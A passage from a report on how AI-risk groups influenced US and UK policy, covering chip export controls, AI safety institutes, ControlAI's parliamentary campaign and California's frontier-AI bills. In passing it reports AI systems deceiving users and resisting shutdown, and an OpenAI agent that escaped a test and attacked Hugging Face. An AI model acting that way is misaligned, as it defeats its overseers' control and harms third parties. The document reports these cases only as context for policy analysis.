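On 7 October 2022, a year before the order, the Biden administration made a larger change with less publicity. It announced export controls that, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, blocked American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China. Congress again did not vote, because existing law lets the Commerce Department decide which technologies need an export licence.

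People from CSET had argued for controls of this kind for years. Saif Khan, a researcher there, published repeatedly on how to restrict China's access to advanced chips. In September 2020, Matheny urged the House Budget Committee to support joint controls with allies on chipmaking equipment. Both men joined the White House in the spring of 2021, Matheny in senior technology posts and Khan at the National Security Council.

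The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) uses records released under the Freedom of Information Act to show that Matheny then recruited another colleague, Ben Buchanan, who directed CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity. Buchanan joined under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, the law that newspapers often cite in stories about placed fellows. Georgetown University kept paying his salary, and the government reimbursed it every month. The news site Semafor later called him "one of the key architects" of the chip restrictions.

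Records show who hired Buchanan, and CSET's publications show what its researchers wanted, but no published document shows who wrote which part of the rule. Matheny had left the White House four months before the announcement. The idea also had powerful supporters outside CSET. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and including Matheny as a member, wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. The Commerce Department justified the rule mainly by China's use of supercomputers for weapons design and surveillance. CSET's alumni probably helped decide how the controls worked, but many more people wanted controls, and most of them were thinking about China's army.

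The Examiner reports complaints of a conflict of interest, because CSET's main donor had also invested in Anthropic, which later urged the Trump administration to keep export controls. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them.

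The chip controls have held up better than the executive order. The 2022 controls stayed in place, although Trump's decision on Nvidia's H200 chips weakened them. The Examiner writes that the Trump administration rescinded the rule on chip exports, but the rule it withdrew in 2025 was a later one, from Biden's last weeks in office, which would have restricted sales to most countries.

### What remained after Trump revoked the order

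Trump repealed Executive Order 14110 within hours of returning to office on 20 January 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Three days later he signed a replacement, directing officials to review everything done under the old order and end whatever hindered American dominance in AI. RAND researchers had warned in an April 2024 paper, which Cruz quoted in his letter, that the order "could be overturned by a new president" and had advised Congress to consider more permanent legislation.

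Some of the order's results outlasted its repeal. *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?*, an explainer by Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that finished documents, such as a government guide to managing the risks of generative AI, were already in use and likely to survive, while unfinished regulations were the most exposed. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule on foreign cloud customers in January 2024 and one on frontier model reports that September, but had completed neither. *AI tug-of-war*, a briefing by the law firm Baker McKenzie, also notes that Commerce had issued no final rule on model reports when Trump revoked the order.

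The delay left the provisions closest to Alstott's recommendations among the easiest to stop. Once an agency has completed a regulation, a new administration normally has to give public notice, take comments and justify its decision before repealing it. Biden's officials had almost fifteen months to reach that stage, but did not do so for these provisions.

The US AI Safety Institute survived the order's repeal because the Commerce Department, which had announced it within days of the order, set it up under existing powers. The institute also had wide support in industry. ARI and a technology trade association had led more than 45 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, in asking Congress to establish the institute in law. ARI was therefore defending something it had campaigned for, but it correctly predicted that the institute would survive under a new name.

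In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In January 2026 Congress approved up to $10 million to expand it, according to Fortune (2026), which also cited a conservative think tank's view that CAISI was underfunded compared with similar institutes abroad. CAISI tested American and Chinese models and published reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

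The White House changed course on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed an order asking companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Companies may refuse, and Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) quotes a clause stating that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing. A source told Axios that David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, had secured the voluntary approach and a shorter testing period despite opposition from colleagues who wanted testing to be compulsory.

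Senator Mark Warner (2026), a Democrat, called the new order a "rehash" of proposals from Biden's order and from several bills in Congress. Officials again set a threshold for frontier models and test the models that pass it. But this similarity doesn't show that the earlier proposals influenced the new order. A simpler explanation is that AI models had become much better at hacking, and the order is mostly about cybersecurity. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* discusses the order alongside a memorandum, signed four days later, that bans the use of advanced AI for unlawful surveillance of Americans. Trump's earlier directives had avoided restrictions of that kind.

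The new arrangement may also leave CAISI with a smaller public role. A letter from Republican Senator Ted Budd's office (2026) cites reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. Under the June order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency run a classified process instead, and the NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. Budd asked the White House to let CAISI keep working and publishing. The think tank Third Way (2026) complained that presidents had built up and torn down the rules for frontier models several times since 2023 "simply by the stroke of a pen".

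### Britain's taskforce, summit and institute

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper that proposed no new AI law and no new regulator. Existing regulators would apply five broad principles, such as fairness and transparency, in their own fields. The paper gave little space to catastrophic risk. In April ministers announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which they compared to the team that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines. The taskforce would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

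In June 2023 Sunak chose the technology investor Ian Hogarth to chair the government's AI taskforce. Two months earlier Hogarth had published an essay in the Financial Times calling for companies to slow "the race to God-like AI". The taskforce, soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, began hiring researchers who could test models for dangerous abilities. Another team of officials prepared an international summit at Bletchley Park. On 1 November the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there on AI risks. Sunak used the summit to turn the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, seven months after the government's AI white paper and without needing a new law.

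Some of the people involved came from AI risk organisations. Paul Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under human control, joined the taskforce's advisory board. The American institute later made him its head of AI safety. Jade Leung, who had co-founded GovAI and then worked at OpenAI, joined the taskforce that autumn and became the institute's chief technology officer. In 2025 she also became the prime minister's AI adviser. The taskforce also worked with outside groups, including the Center for AI Safety and the Alignment Research Center's testing team, which is now a separate organisation called METR. Others involved had no such background. Hogarth came from start-ups, and most of the officials were career civil servants.

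The appointments are on the public record, and a speech Sunak gave a week before the summit adds to the evidence of nonprofit influence. In it he quoted the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. However, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had also signed it, and Sunak had met all three in Downing Street in May, days before its publication. The companies and the nonprofits were giving him much the same warning, and no published record shows which of them persuaded him, or whether he needed persuading.

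### Cronyism, narrowness and the shortage of experts

Critics objected that the government seemed to be taking advice from a small group of people who knew one another well. To them, it looked as if friends were giving each other jobs in a field they had defined. Many of the advisers had worked for the same organisations, taken money from the same donors or attended the same effective altruist events. Hogarth had invested in AI start-ups, including Anthropic, and had to agree with the department how to handle his conflicts of interest.

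The other complaint was about what the advisers left out. Shortly before the summit, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and academics told Sunak in an open letter that the event had marginalised the people AI was already affecting. They wanted ministers to discuss employers who used algorithms to dismiss staff and police who used unreliable face recognition. The summit had few places for such groups, while the main AI companies all attended.

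Defenders answer that in 2023 almost no one else had the relevant knowledge. Sella Nevo, who directs a RAND centre on the security of AI, made this argument about the United States to VentureBeat. He said that until recently effective altruists had been one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, so an employer seeking people with long experience would inevitably find many of them. The same was true in London, where the taskforce needed researchers who could test whether a language model might help someone build a weapon.

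This is a good defence of the technical appointments. Few university departments or consultancies had tested models for such abilities, and an institute that excluded everyone with links to effective altruism would have struggled to start work. But it doesn't explain the guest list at Bletchley. Britain had plenty of experts on employment, policing and discrimination, and inviting more of them would not have slowed the testing. Coefficient Giving and other donors had also paid for much of the training and research that made these candidates the most experienced, so the shortage of alternatives partly reflected their earlier funding choices.

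### From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

Labour won the July 2024 election and kept the institute. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would study how criminals and hostile states could use AI, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a joint team with the Home Office on criminal misuse. This made things worse for the critics of 2023, because the government had explicitly excluded bias, one of the present-day harms they cared about, from the institute's focus. The AI risk groups lost less, since work on biological weapons, hacking and loss of control continued.

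The institute now employs "over a hundred exceptional technical experts", according to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. In his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), he compared it to the first four factory inspectors, whose posts Parliament created in 1833 after unenforced laws to protect child workers had achieved little. The comparison overstates the institute's powers, because the institute has no law to enforce.

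The institute's budget is rising. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced £500 million on top of £200 million from the last spending review. The new money also has to pay for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, and the government has not said how much of it the institute will get.

The institute's main asset is access to unreleased models. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) write in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that it was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding security flaws. Cavanaugh was a summer fellow at GovAI at the time and could be expected to praise the institute, but Anthropic's decision to grant access is a matter of fact. The institute has also reported unwelcome results. Constantin (2026) writes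 in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* that the institute found two OpenAI tools had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours.

The institute cannot demand any of this access. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that the institute is not a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation. Cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, learn of an accident, or get a response when its safety assessment differs from the company's. The report lists ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of any power to inspect a model or to halt its use.

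The institute has no powers, but it does have the prime minister's attention. In late November 2026 it briefed Andy Burnham, who had taken office in July, on the risk that AI systems would soon improve themselves with little or no human involvement. He had its letter published, repeated the warning to senior MPs and announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. Prime ministers can now get this kind of advice from their own staff, whereas in 2023 they had to go to companies, academics and nonprofits.

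### The missing AI bill

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's plans for Parliament, repeated the aim more vaguely. More than two years later, and under a new prime minister, the government has not introduced a bill.

Ministers have given several reasons for not introducing an AI bill. At the Labour conference in autumn 2026, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports his argument that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the data centres to build it and copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. A technology lawyer told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. Training on other people's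 work without a licence can lead to a lawsuit but is unlikely to be a crime, and developers can buy licences. Two weeks later, in his speech at Imperial College, Narayan said the government would legislate "wherever necessary".

By December the official position was that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate common safeguards, and consider a law of its own afterwards, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further, telling the BBC that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed its own law. He also opposed a legal requirement for independent tests before release. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

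A smaller measure would give the government some of the powers the committee wants. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that in October the government proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, giving it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Burnham has promised to pass the bill. His office's summary mentions hospitals, energy companies and data centres but not the inspection of AI developers, so the clause's importance remains uncertain. The clause would still fall well short of the binding rules Labour promised and of what ControlAI has been asking MPs to support.

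### Why the order fell and the institute survived

The British institute had no more legal protection than Biden's order, since a minister could close it without a vote in Parliament. The reasons it survived must therefore be political.

The institute survived a change of government and the order did not, partly because of who took office. Labour had not campaigned against the institute, and Kyle wanted to strengthen it. Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order, and Republicans in Congress already disliked its use of the Defense Production Act, a law meant for national defence, to collect information from AI companies. If Britain had elected a party that saw AI safety as a threat to free speech, the new government might have scrapped the institute too.

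The American institute also survived under the president who revoked the order, which party politics can't explain. Both institutes gave their governments early knowledge of new models and staff who could interpret it. Neither could fine a company or delay a product, so the companies had little reason to want them closed, and several of the largest asked Congress to protect the American one. The order's reporting rules, by contrast, would have imposed duties on companies, and no agency had come to depend on the information because Commerce never finished the rules.

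The UK institute passes the three tests for a durable policy because it operates, has money, and has outlasted a change of party. The American institute passes more narrowly, since its budget is small and there is doubt about whether it may publish, while the reporting duties in Section 4 fail the tests.

The British success has given ministers a reason not to impose the binding rules on AI companies that some AI risk groups wanted. Voluntary access to American models helped the institute survive, and the Guardian reported, as Constantin notes, that officials fear the institute would lose its early access if a new regulator were created.

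## Testimony and private briefings for legislators

Legislators are easier to meet than ministers, and there are far more of them. An outside group can reach them through public testimony or private briefings. For public testimony, a committee invites witnesses, often including critics of the group, and its members question them. Anyone can read the transcript afterwards. Private briefings usually happen at the group's request, nobody has to keep a record, and the legislator may hear only one side.

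A group can testify only if a committee invites it, but it can offer to brief every member of a parliament. Either can lead a legislator to question a minister, sign a statement, or propose an amendment or a bill. A question takes the legislator a few minutes, while a bill can take weeks of work and usually fails. For American charities, a briefing that urges support for a particular bill counts against their lobbying allowance, but testimony requested by a committee does not.

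### The Senate's hearings and forums in 2023

The best-known AI hearings of 2023 took place in a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. In May Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told them a new agency should license the most capable models. In July they heard from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and two AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Amodei warned that within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out biological attacks. None of the four worked for an AI risk nonprofit. But Bengio and Russell had signed the Future of Life Institute's March letter calling for a pause, so senators heard much of the nonprofits' case from university professors.

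Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, also held nine AI Insight Forums between September and December. They combined elements of a hearing and a private briefing, as his office chose the guests and published their written statements but kept journalists and the public out. Technology executives dominated the first forum, and AI risk groups joined later ones. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, attended in October. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, attended the December forum on catastrophic risks. So did Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who thinks fears of extinction are overblown.

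In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a policy roadmap based on the forums. They recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI research, left most decisions about safety rules to Senate committees, and did not propose licences.

### The licensing proposals

Congressional staff had seen a licensing plan before Altman testified. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott of RAND emailed a detailed proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a network of policy groups set up by the founder of eBay. He wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. He wanted licences to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems. He stressed that the proposal was not a RAND report and asked recipients to keep it and his name off the public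 internet. A RAND spokesperson confirmed the email and said Alstott had wanted privacy because the document was not final. If Politico had not obtained the email, outsiders would probably never have learned that the proposal was circulating in Congress.

Alstott made a similar case in public that September, at the hearing where he gave his six recommendations. The safety review he proposed there would have worked much like a licence. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", which suggests that they confirmed a fear he already had. He acted on that fear in December 2024, when he and colleagues from both parties introduced a bill to create an office in the Commerce Department that would review frontier models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. Romney retired from the Senate a few weeks later, and the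 bill lapsed.

Blumenthal and Hawley had published a framework in September 2023, shortly before Alstott testified. They wanted an independent body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for risky uses such as face recognition. Alstott's private proposal also included licensing, but that is weak evidence that he influenced the framework, because Altman had suggested licences to both senators in person and Microsoft supported the idea too. Face recognition is also not among the dangers that most worry AI risk groups.

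Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who attended the first Insight Forum, told Politico that only some firms could afford to comply with licensing, so it "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Coefficient Giving, said rules for frontier models would instead burden companies like OpenAI and Anthropic and give an advantage to start-ups whose less dangerous systems would need no licence.

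The effect on start-ups depends on where the threshold is set. A start-up that builds small models would be better off under Levine's version, but one that hoped to catch up with OpenAI would need a licence just as it became a serious competitor. Raji's objection is strongest in that second case. Altman asked for licences, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed them because the policy "looks like picking winners".

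Congress never enacted the framework, which was an outline rather than a bill. In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a federal testing programme before release. Congress has not passed it.

### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

British researchers who worried about advanced AI began by giving evidence to committees. In 2016 the Commons Science and Technology Committee heard from the Future of Humanity Institute, a now-closed Oxford research centre that studied extinction risks, for its inquiry into robotics and AI. The committee thought it was too soon for rules covering the whole field and recommended a standing commission on AI. The government later set up an advisory centre on data ethics instead.

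In late 2024, ControlAI's staff began writing to legislators they had never met to ask for meetings. Leticia García Martínez, who leads this work, describes it in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to politicians and the rest to their staff. About two fifths were with MPs, a third with members of the House of Lords, and the remainder with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Many of the legislators had never thought about the subject, and were surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer has programmed it to do so.

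ControlAI asks each legislator to support a three-paragraph statement. The statement cites warnings of extinction from scientists and company heads, describes superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. Staff and MPs who saw an early version told García Martínez that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". She kept the word, and by 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories, including a former AI minister, Viscount Camrose. Ninety-three of them sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the two houses, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures, which have little say over national security.

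About 48.5 per cent of the politicians who met with the campaign and had not already backed it signed afterwards, according to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author. That is a high rate for such an alarming text, but politicians who agreed to a meeting were probably more open to the argument than those who ignored the email. The campaign had held a little over 160 meetings, which at that rate would yield about 80 signatures. This is fewer than it collected, so dozens of politicians probably signed before a briefing or without one.

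The number of signatures does not support García Martínez's claim that ControlAI's message is now spreading "faster and faster". She writes that after the first 40 or 50 supporters the campaign began to spread by itself, because signatories introduced their colleagues. But ControlAI passed 100 signatures in December 2025, after roughly a year, which is about eight a month, and gained about five a month over the next five months. In late July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still put the total at "more than 125". García Martínez has better evidence that supporters were doing more. She also credits events that ControlAI did not control, particularly the spread of sexualised deepfakes, which made some legislators doubt that existing law was adequate.

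### Questions, debates and an amendment

The first visible results were questions and debates. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, the Conservative Lord Fairfax opened a House of Lords debate on superintelligence on 8 January 2026 by warning that Britain might have only five years to protect itself. Three weeks later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, led another debate, on an international moratorium, and began by thanking ControlAI "for the support it is giving me". His remark is unusually good evidence of a private briefing campaign because it comes from the legislator himself and is recorded in Hansard.

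On 3 February Baroness Berger, who speaks for ControlAI's campaign in the Lords, asked ministers when they expected superintelligence. According to Hansard, Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts thought AI could exceed human abilities by 2030. Campaigners can later quote such answers as a minister's view on the record, but the answers do not commit the government to anything. When peers asked about AI legislation in July, the minister pointed to a planned bill on regulation for growth, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

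Proposing an amendment is a more serious commitment than signing a statement, because someone has to work out what the law would do. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, who had signed ControlAI's statement, proposed new clause 12 (NC12) to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI says it advised on the text. Eleven other MPs put their names to the clause: seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent.

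NC12 would have let the government take powers to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency. Ministers would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important network and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as severe, large-scale harm to human life. They would have to report to Parliament within seven days. Data centres would need to have shutdown equipment and a secure line to the government, and to hold regular drills. Ministers would also publish a report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including "superintelligent AI".

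MPs debated Sobel's amendment, NC12, on 16 June with many others, as Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records. They voted on three proposals that day and rejected one, on digital sovereignty, by 255 votes to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). There is no sign that ministers accepted NC12. In October, however, the government proposed its own addition to the bill, a clause that would let it inspect and test the systems of AI companies. NC12 may have helped to put AI developers on the agenda for a bill about cyber security. But inspection is a different power from shutdown, and by October ministers had other reasons to act. In July, for example, an OpenAI agent had escaped a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

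### The draft bill to ban superintelligence

By the summer of 2026 ControlAI was asking for much more than it had in its statement. On 7 September it published a complete draft law, and the next day Sobel introduced it in the Commons. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security because it can defeat or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly develops such a system could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

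This definition won't go out of date as computers get faster, but nobody can be sure whether a system fits it until someone has built the system. The bill therefore also regulates what it calls precursors. Large suppliers of AI computing power would have to record who uses it and for what. Developers would have to take precautions against making their models better at hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money or developing dangerous technology.

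The bill would also ban automated AI research, in which an AI system chooses the aims or methods without a person approving them in advance at each stage. The maximum penalty is again life imprisonment. In principle, a researcher could face it for letting a model plan its own training experiments, even if the result was far from superintelligence. These clauses would restrict a good deal of ordinary frontier development, although ControlAI presents the bill as a ban on one extreme technology. Some of the draft's cross-references are also wrong. For example, the clause setting the penalty for ignoring the precautions cites a subsection that contains no offence.

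Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher introduce a bill with a short speech. Such bills very rarely become law without government support, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Ministers said they would not back a ban but were exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

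Three days after Sobel's speech, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham, the prime minister, asking him to support the bill and use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, counts 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service among them. The letter measures support for a ban better than the earlier statement with 125 signatures, which asked only for binding regulation, and it shows that a large group of legislators was willing to go further.

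The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for Friday 13 November. Ten Minute Rule bills come after other backbenchers' bills on Fridays and often get no debate. No account of a debate on Sobel's bill has appeared.

Other legislators were pressing for AI laws at the same time for different reasons. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill to protect people's rights, according to The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026). If the government does legislate, it will be hard to tell how much ControlAI contributed.

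ControlAI has taken the same method abroad. It claims credit for hearings in Canada. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, who testified at them, writes that it had only one employee in the country beforehand (Andrea, 2026). In the United States, its staff had briefed 18 members of Congress and aides in more than 90 offices by May 2026. That September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026), but a Republican Congress is unlikely to pass it.

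### The comparison with eight other campaigns

The forum post by lgonza and a co-author is the only detailed attempt to judge whether ControlAI's results in Parliament are unusual. They compared ControlAI with eight British campaigns, chosen for variety, and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient they had found. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded and which works with ControlAI, and ControlAI commented on a draft of the post. The writers disclose these ties and recommend that donors give ControlAI more money.

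The post deserves credit for comparing ControlAI with well-known, fairly successful campaigns, which made the test harder. But the campaigns counted different things. One collected pledges from voters, another signed up local councillors, and a third, Results UK, counted members of parliamentary groups over 40 years. The ranking changes if the comparison includes only members of the House of Commons. The rates in the last column are calculated from the post's figures.

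| Campaign | Supporters | Time | MPs gained per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 legislators, about 46 of them MPs | 16 months | About 3 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 legislators, 192 of them MPs | 5.5 years | About 3 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 MPs | 12 months | About 7 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | About 10 |
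| Conservative Environment Network | More than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | Under 1 |

On this measure, ControlAI recruited MPs about as fast as Zero Hour, which had one or two people working on Parliament to ControlAI's three, and much more slowly than the People's Pledge. But ControlAI arguably had a harder task, because it started with an unfamiliar subject and no contacts. Most voters already wanted a referendum on the EU when the People's Pledge began, and Parliament had declared a climate emergency before Zero Hour existed. Given that difference, 46 MPs is a respectable result for three people.

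The authors also rate ControlAI's request as demanding, more so than the parliamentary motion that MPs signed for the Big Ask. This is doubtful for Labour MPs, because ControlAI's statement asked their government to keep a promise from their own manifesto, a fairly safe request for a backbencher to sign.

Even an accurate count of signatures would be a poor guide to whether a campaign will change the law. Zero Hour has almost twice as many supporters as ControlAI, and its bill has not passed. The Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 at the 2024 election. The Big Ask did secure the Climate Change Act 2008, after about 200,000 people had written to their MPs and ministers had adopted the bill as their own.

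ControlAI has had much less contact with ministers, although it has briefed the prime minister's office. The paper found records of at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. It cautions that the comparison is not like-for-like, because ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers. But most of the people ControlAI has persuaded can only ask ministers to act.

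## Writing and sponsoring state bills in the US

An American state legislator has a much better chance of passing a law than a British backbencher. By 2024 Congress had held many hearings on AI without passing any rules for frontier developers, so several AI risk nonprofits took their proposals to state legislatures.

Supporters of state laws often say the laws fill a gap that Congress left. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, which backed California's law, wanted the state to act "while our national leaders dither", in a statement published by Encode (2025). When Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed a similar law a year later, he complained that many people in Washington were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026).

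One state's law can bind the whole industry because a developer must obey the law in every state where it operates, and no large AI company would stop doing business in California or New York. Training a frontier model costs too much for a company to train separate versions for California and the rest of the country. If California makes a company publish a safety plan, people in Ohio can read it too. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, pointed out that California's law was unusual in regulating the companies that build AI models rather than the businesses that use them to deal with customers.

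### What a bill's sponsors do

To sponsor a bill in California, an outside group first has to find a legislator to author it. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, authored the bills on frontier AI. The sponsor supplies an outline or draft text, which the author's staff and the legislature's lawyers turn into a bill. The sponsor then collects letters of support, finds witnesses for hearings and answers questions from other offices. When opponents ask for changes, the sponsor advises the author, who decides which to accept.

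California publishes the names of a bill's sponsors. For SB 53, which became law in 2025, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) lists three organisations under "Source": Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. The listing shows that they officially backed the bill, but not who wrote each clause. A letter from the Secure AI Project and its allies suggests close involvement in the drafting, because it matches the bill's provisions one by one to the recommendations of an expert report and cites one provision by its section number. A careful outsider could have written the same letter, though it would have been easier for people who had helped write the bill.

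Of the bill's three sponsors, Encode and the Secure AI Project cared most about severe risks from frontier models. Olle's group, which works on economic policy, also wanted CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. Olle called it a "public option for cloud computing". CalCompute gave universities and others with little interest in catastrophic risk a reason to support the bill. By September 2025 the list of supporters had 56 entries, including the University of California, two large union organisations and several parents' groups. Encode appeared three times under slightly different names.

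### SB 1047 and the veto

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode (then called Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action sponsored Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, in 2024. The bill covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations, the same computing threshold as President Biden's executive order.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) later summarised what the bill would have required. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a safety plan, protection against theft and the ability to shut the whole system down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk. Outside auditors would have checked compliance, and a new state board would have set standards for the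 auditors and updated the bill's scope. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to find out whether customers planned to train such a model.

If a model caused death, injury or serious damage, its developer could have owed up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or up to 30 per cent for a repeat offence. For a model that cost $100 million in computing to train, the maximum would have been $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat offence.

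OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. So did investors such as Andreessen Horowitz, who argued that liability would discourage developers from releasing models openly. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened against it. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) calls this an unusual step on a state bill. Anthropic asked for changes and got many of them. It then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without fully endorsing it. Both houses passed the bill in August 2024.

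Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of September. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could create "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider how people would use a model and was not based on evidence. But he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe and accepted that the state might have to act on its own if Congress did nothing.

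Newsom's complaint about size is hard to reconcile with his signing of SB 53 a year later, which also covers only the largest models and places its heaviest duties on even fewer companies. The two bills differed much more in what they required of developers, so the shutdown requirement, the ban on risky releases and the penalties probably mattered more to the veto than he indicated in his message.

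### The governor's working group

After the veto, Newsom asked three experts to lead a working group on frontier models: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, so the bill's opponents could not easily dismiss the group as supporters of it.

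Their final report, in June 2025, did not endorse any particular bill. It recommended that developers disclose how they assess and reduce risks, that outsiders evaluate those efforts, that companies report serious incidents to the government, and that whistleblowers get stronger protection. The group described its approach as "trust but verify" and compared AI companies with tobacco firms, which had hidden what they knew about smoking and cancer.

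The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that bills in California, New York and Michigan had moved from liability towards transparency, partly in response to the fight over SB 1047. The sponsors of SB 53 could now present each duty in the bill as something the governor's own experts had recommended. This makes the sponsors' influence harder to measure, since some of the ideas in the experts' report had already appeared in SB 1047 and in voluntary promises by AI companies.

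### How SB 53 changed

Wiener began with a much smaller bill. The version the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) examined in April protected whistleblowers at companies that had spent at least $100 million on computing to train a model, and it started the planning for CalCompute. The committee received no opposition in time for its hearing. The Senate passed the bill 37–0 in May.

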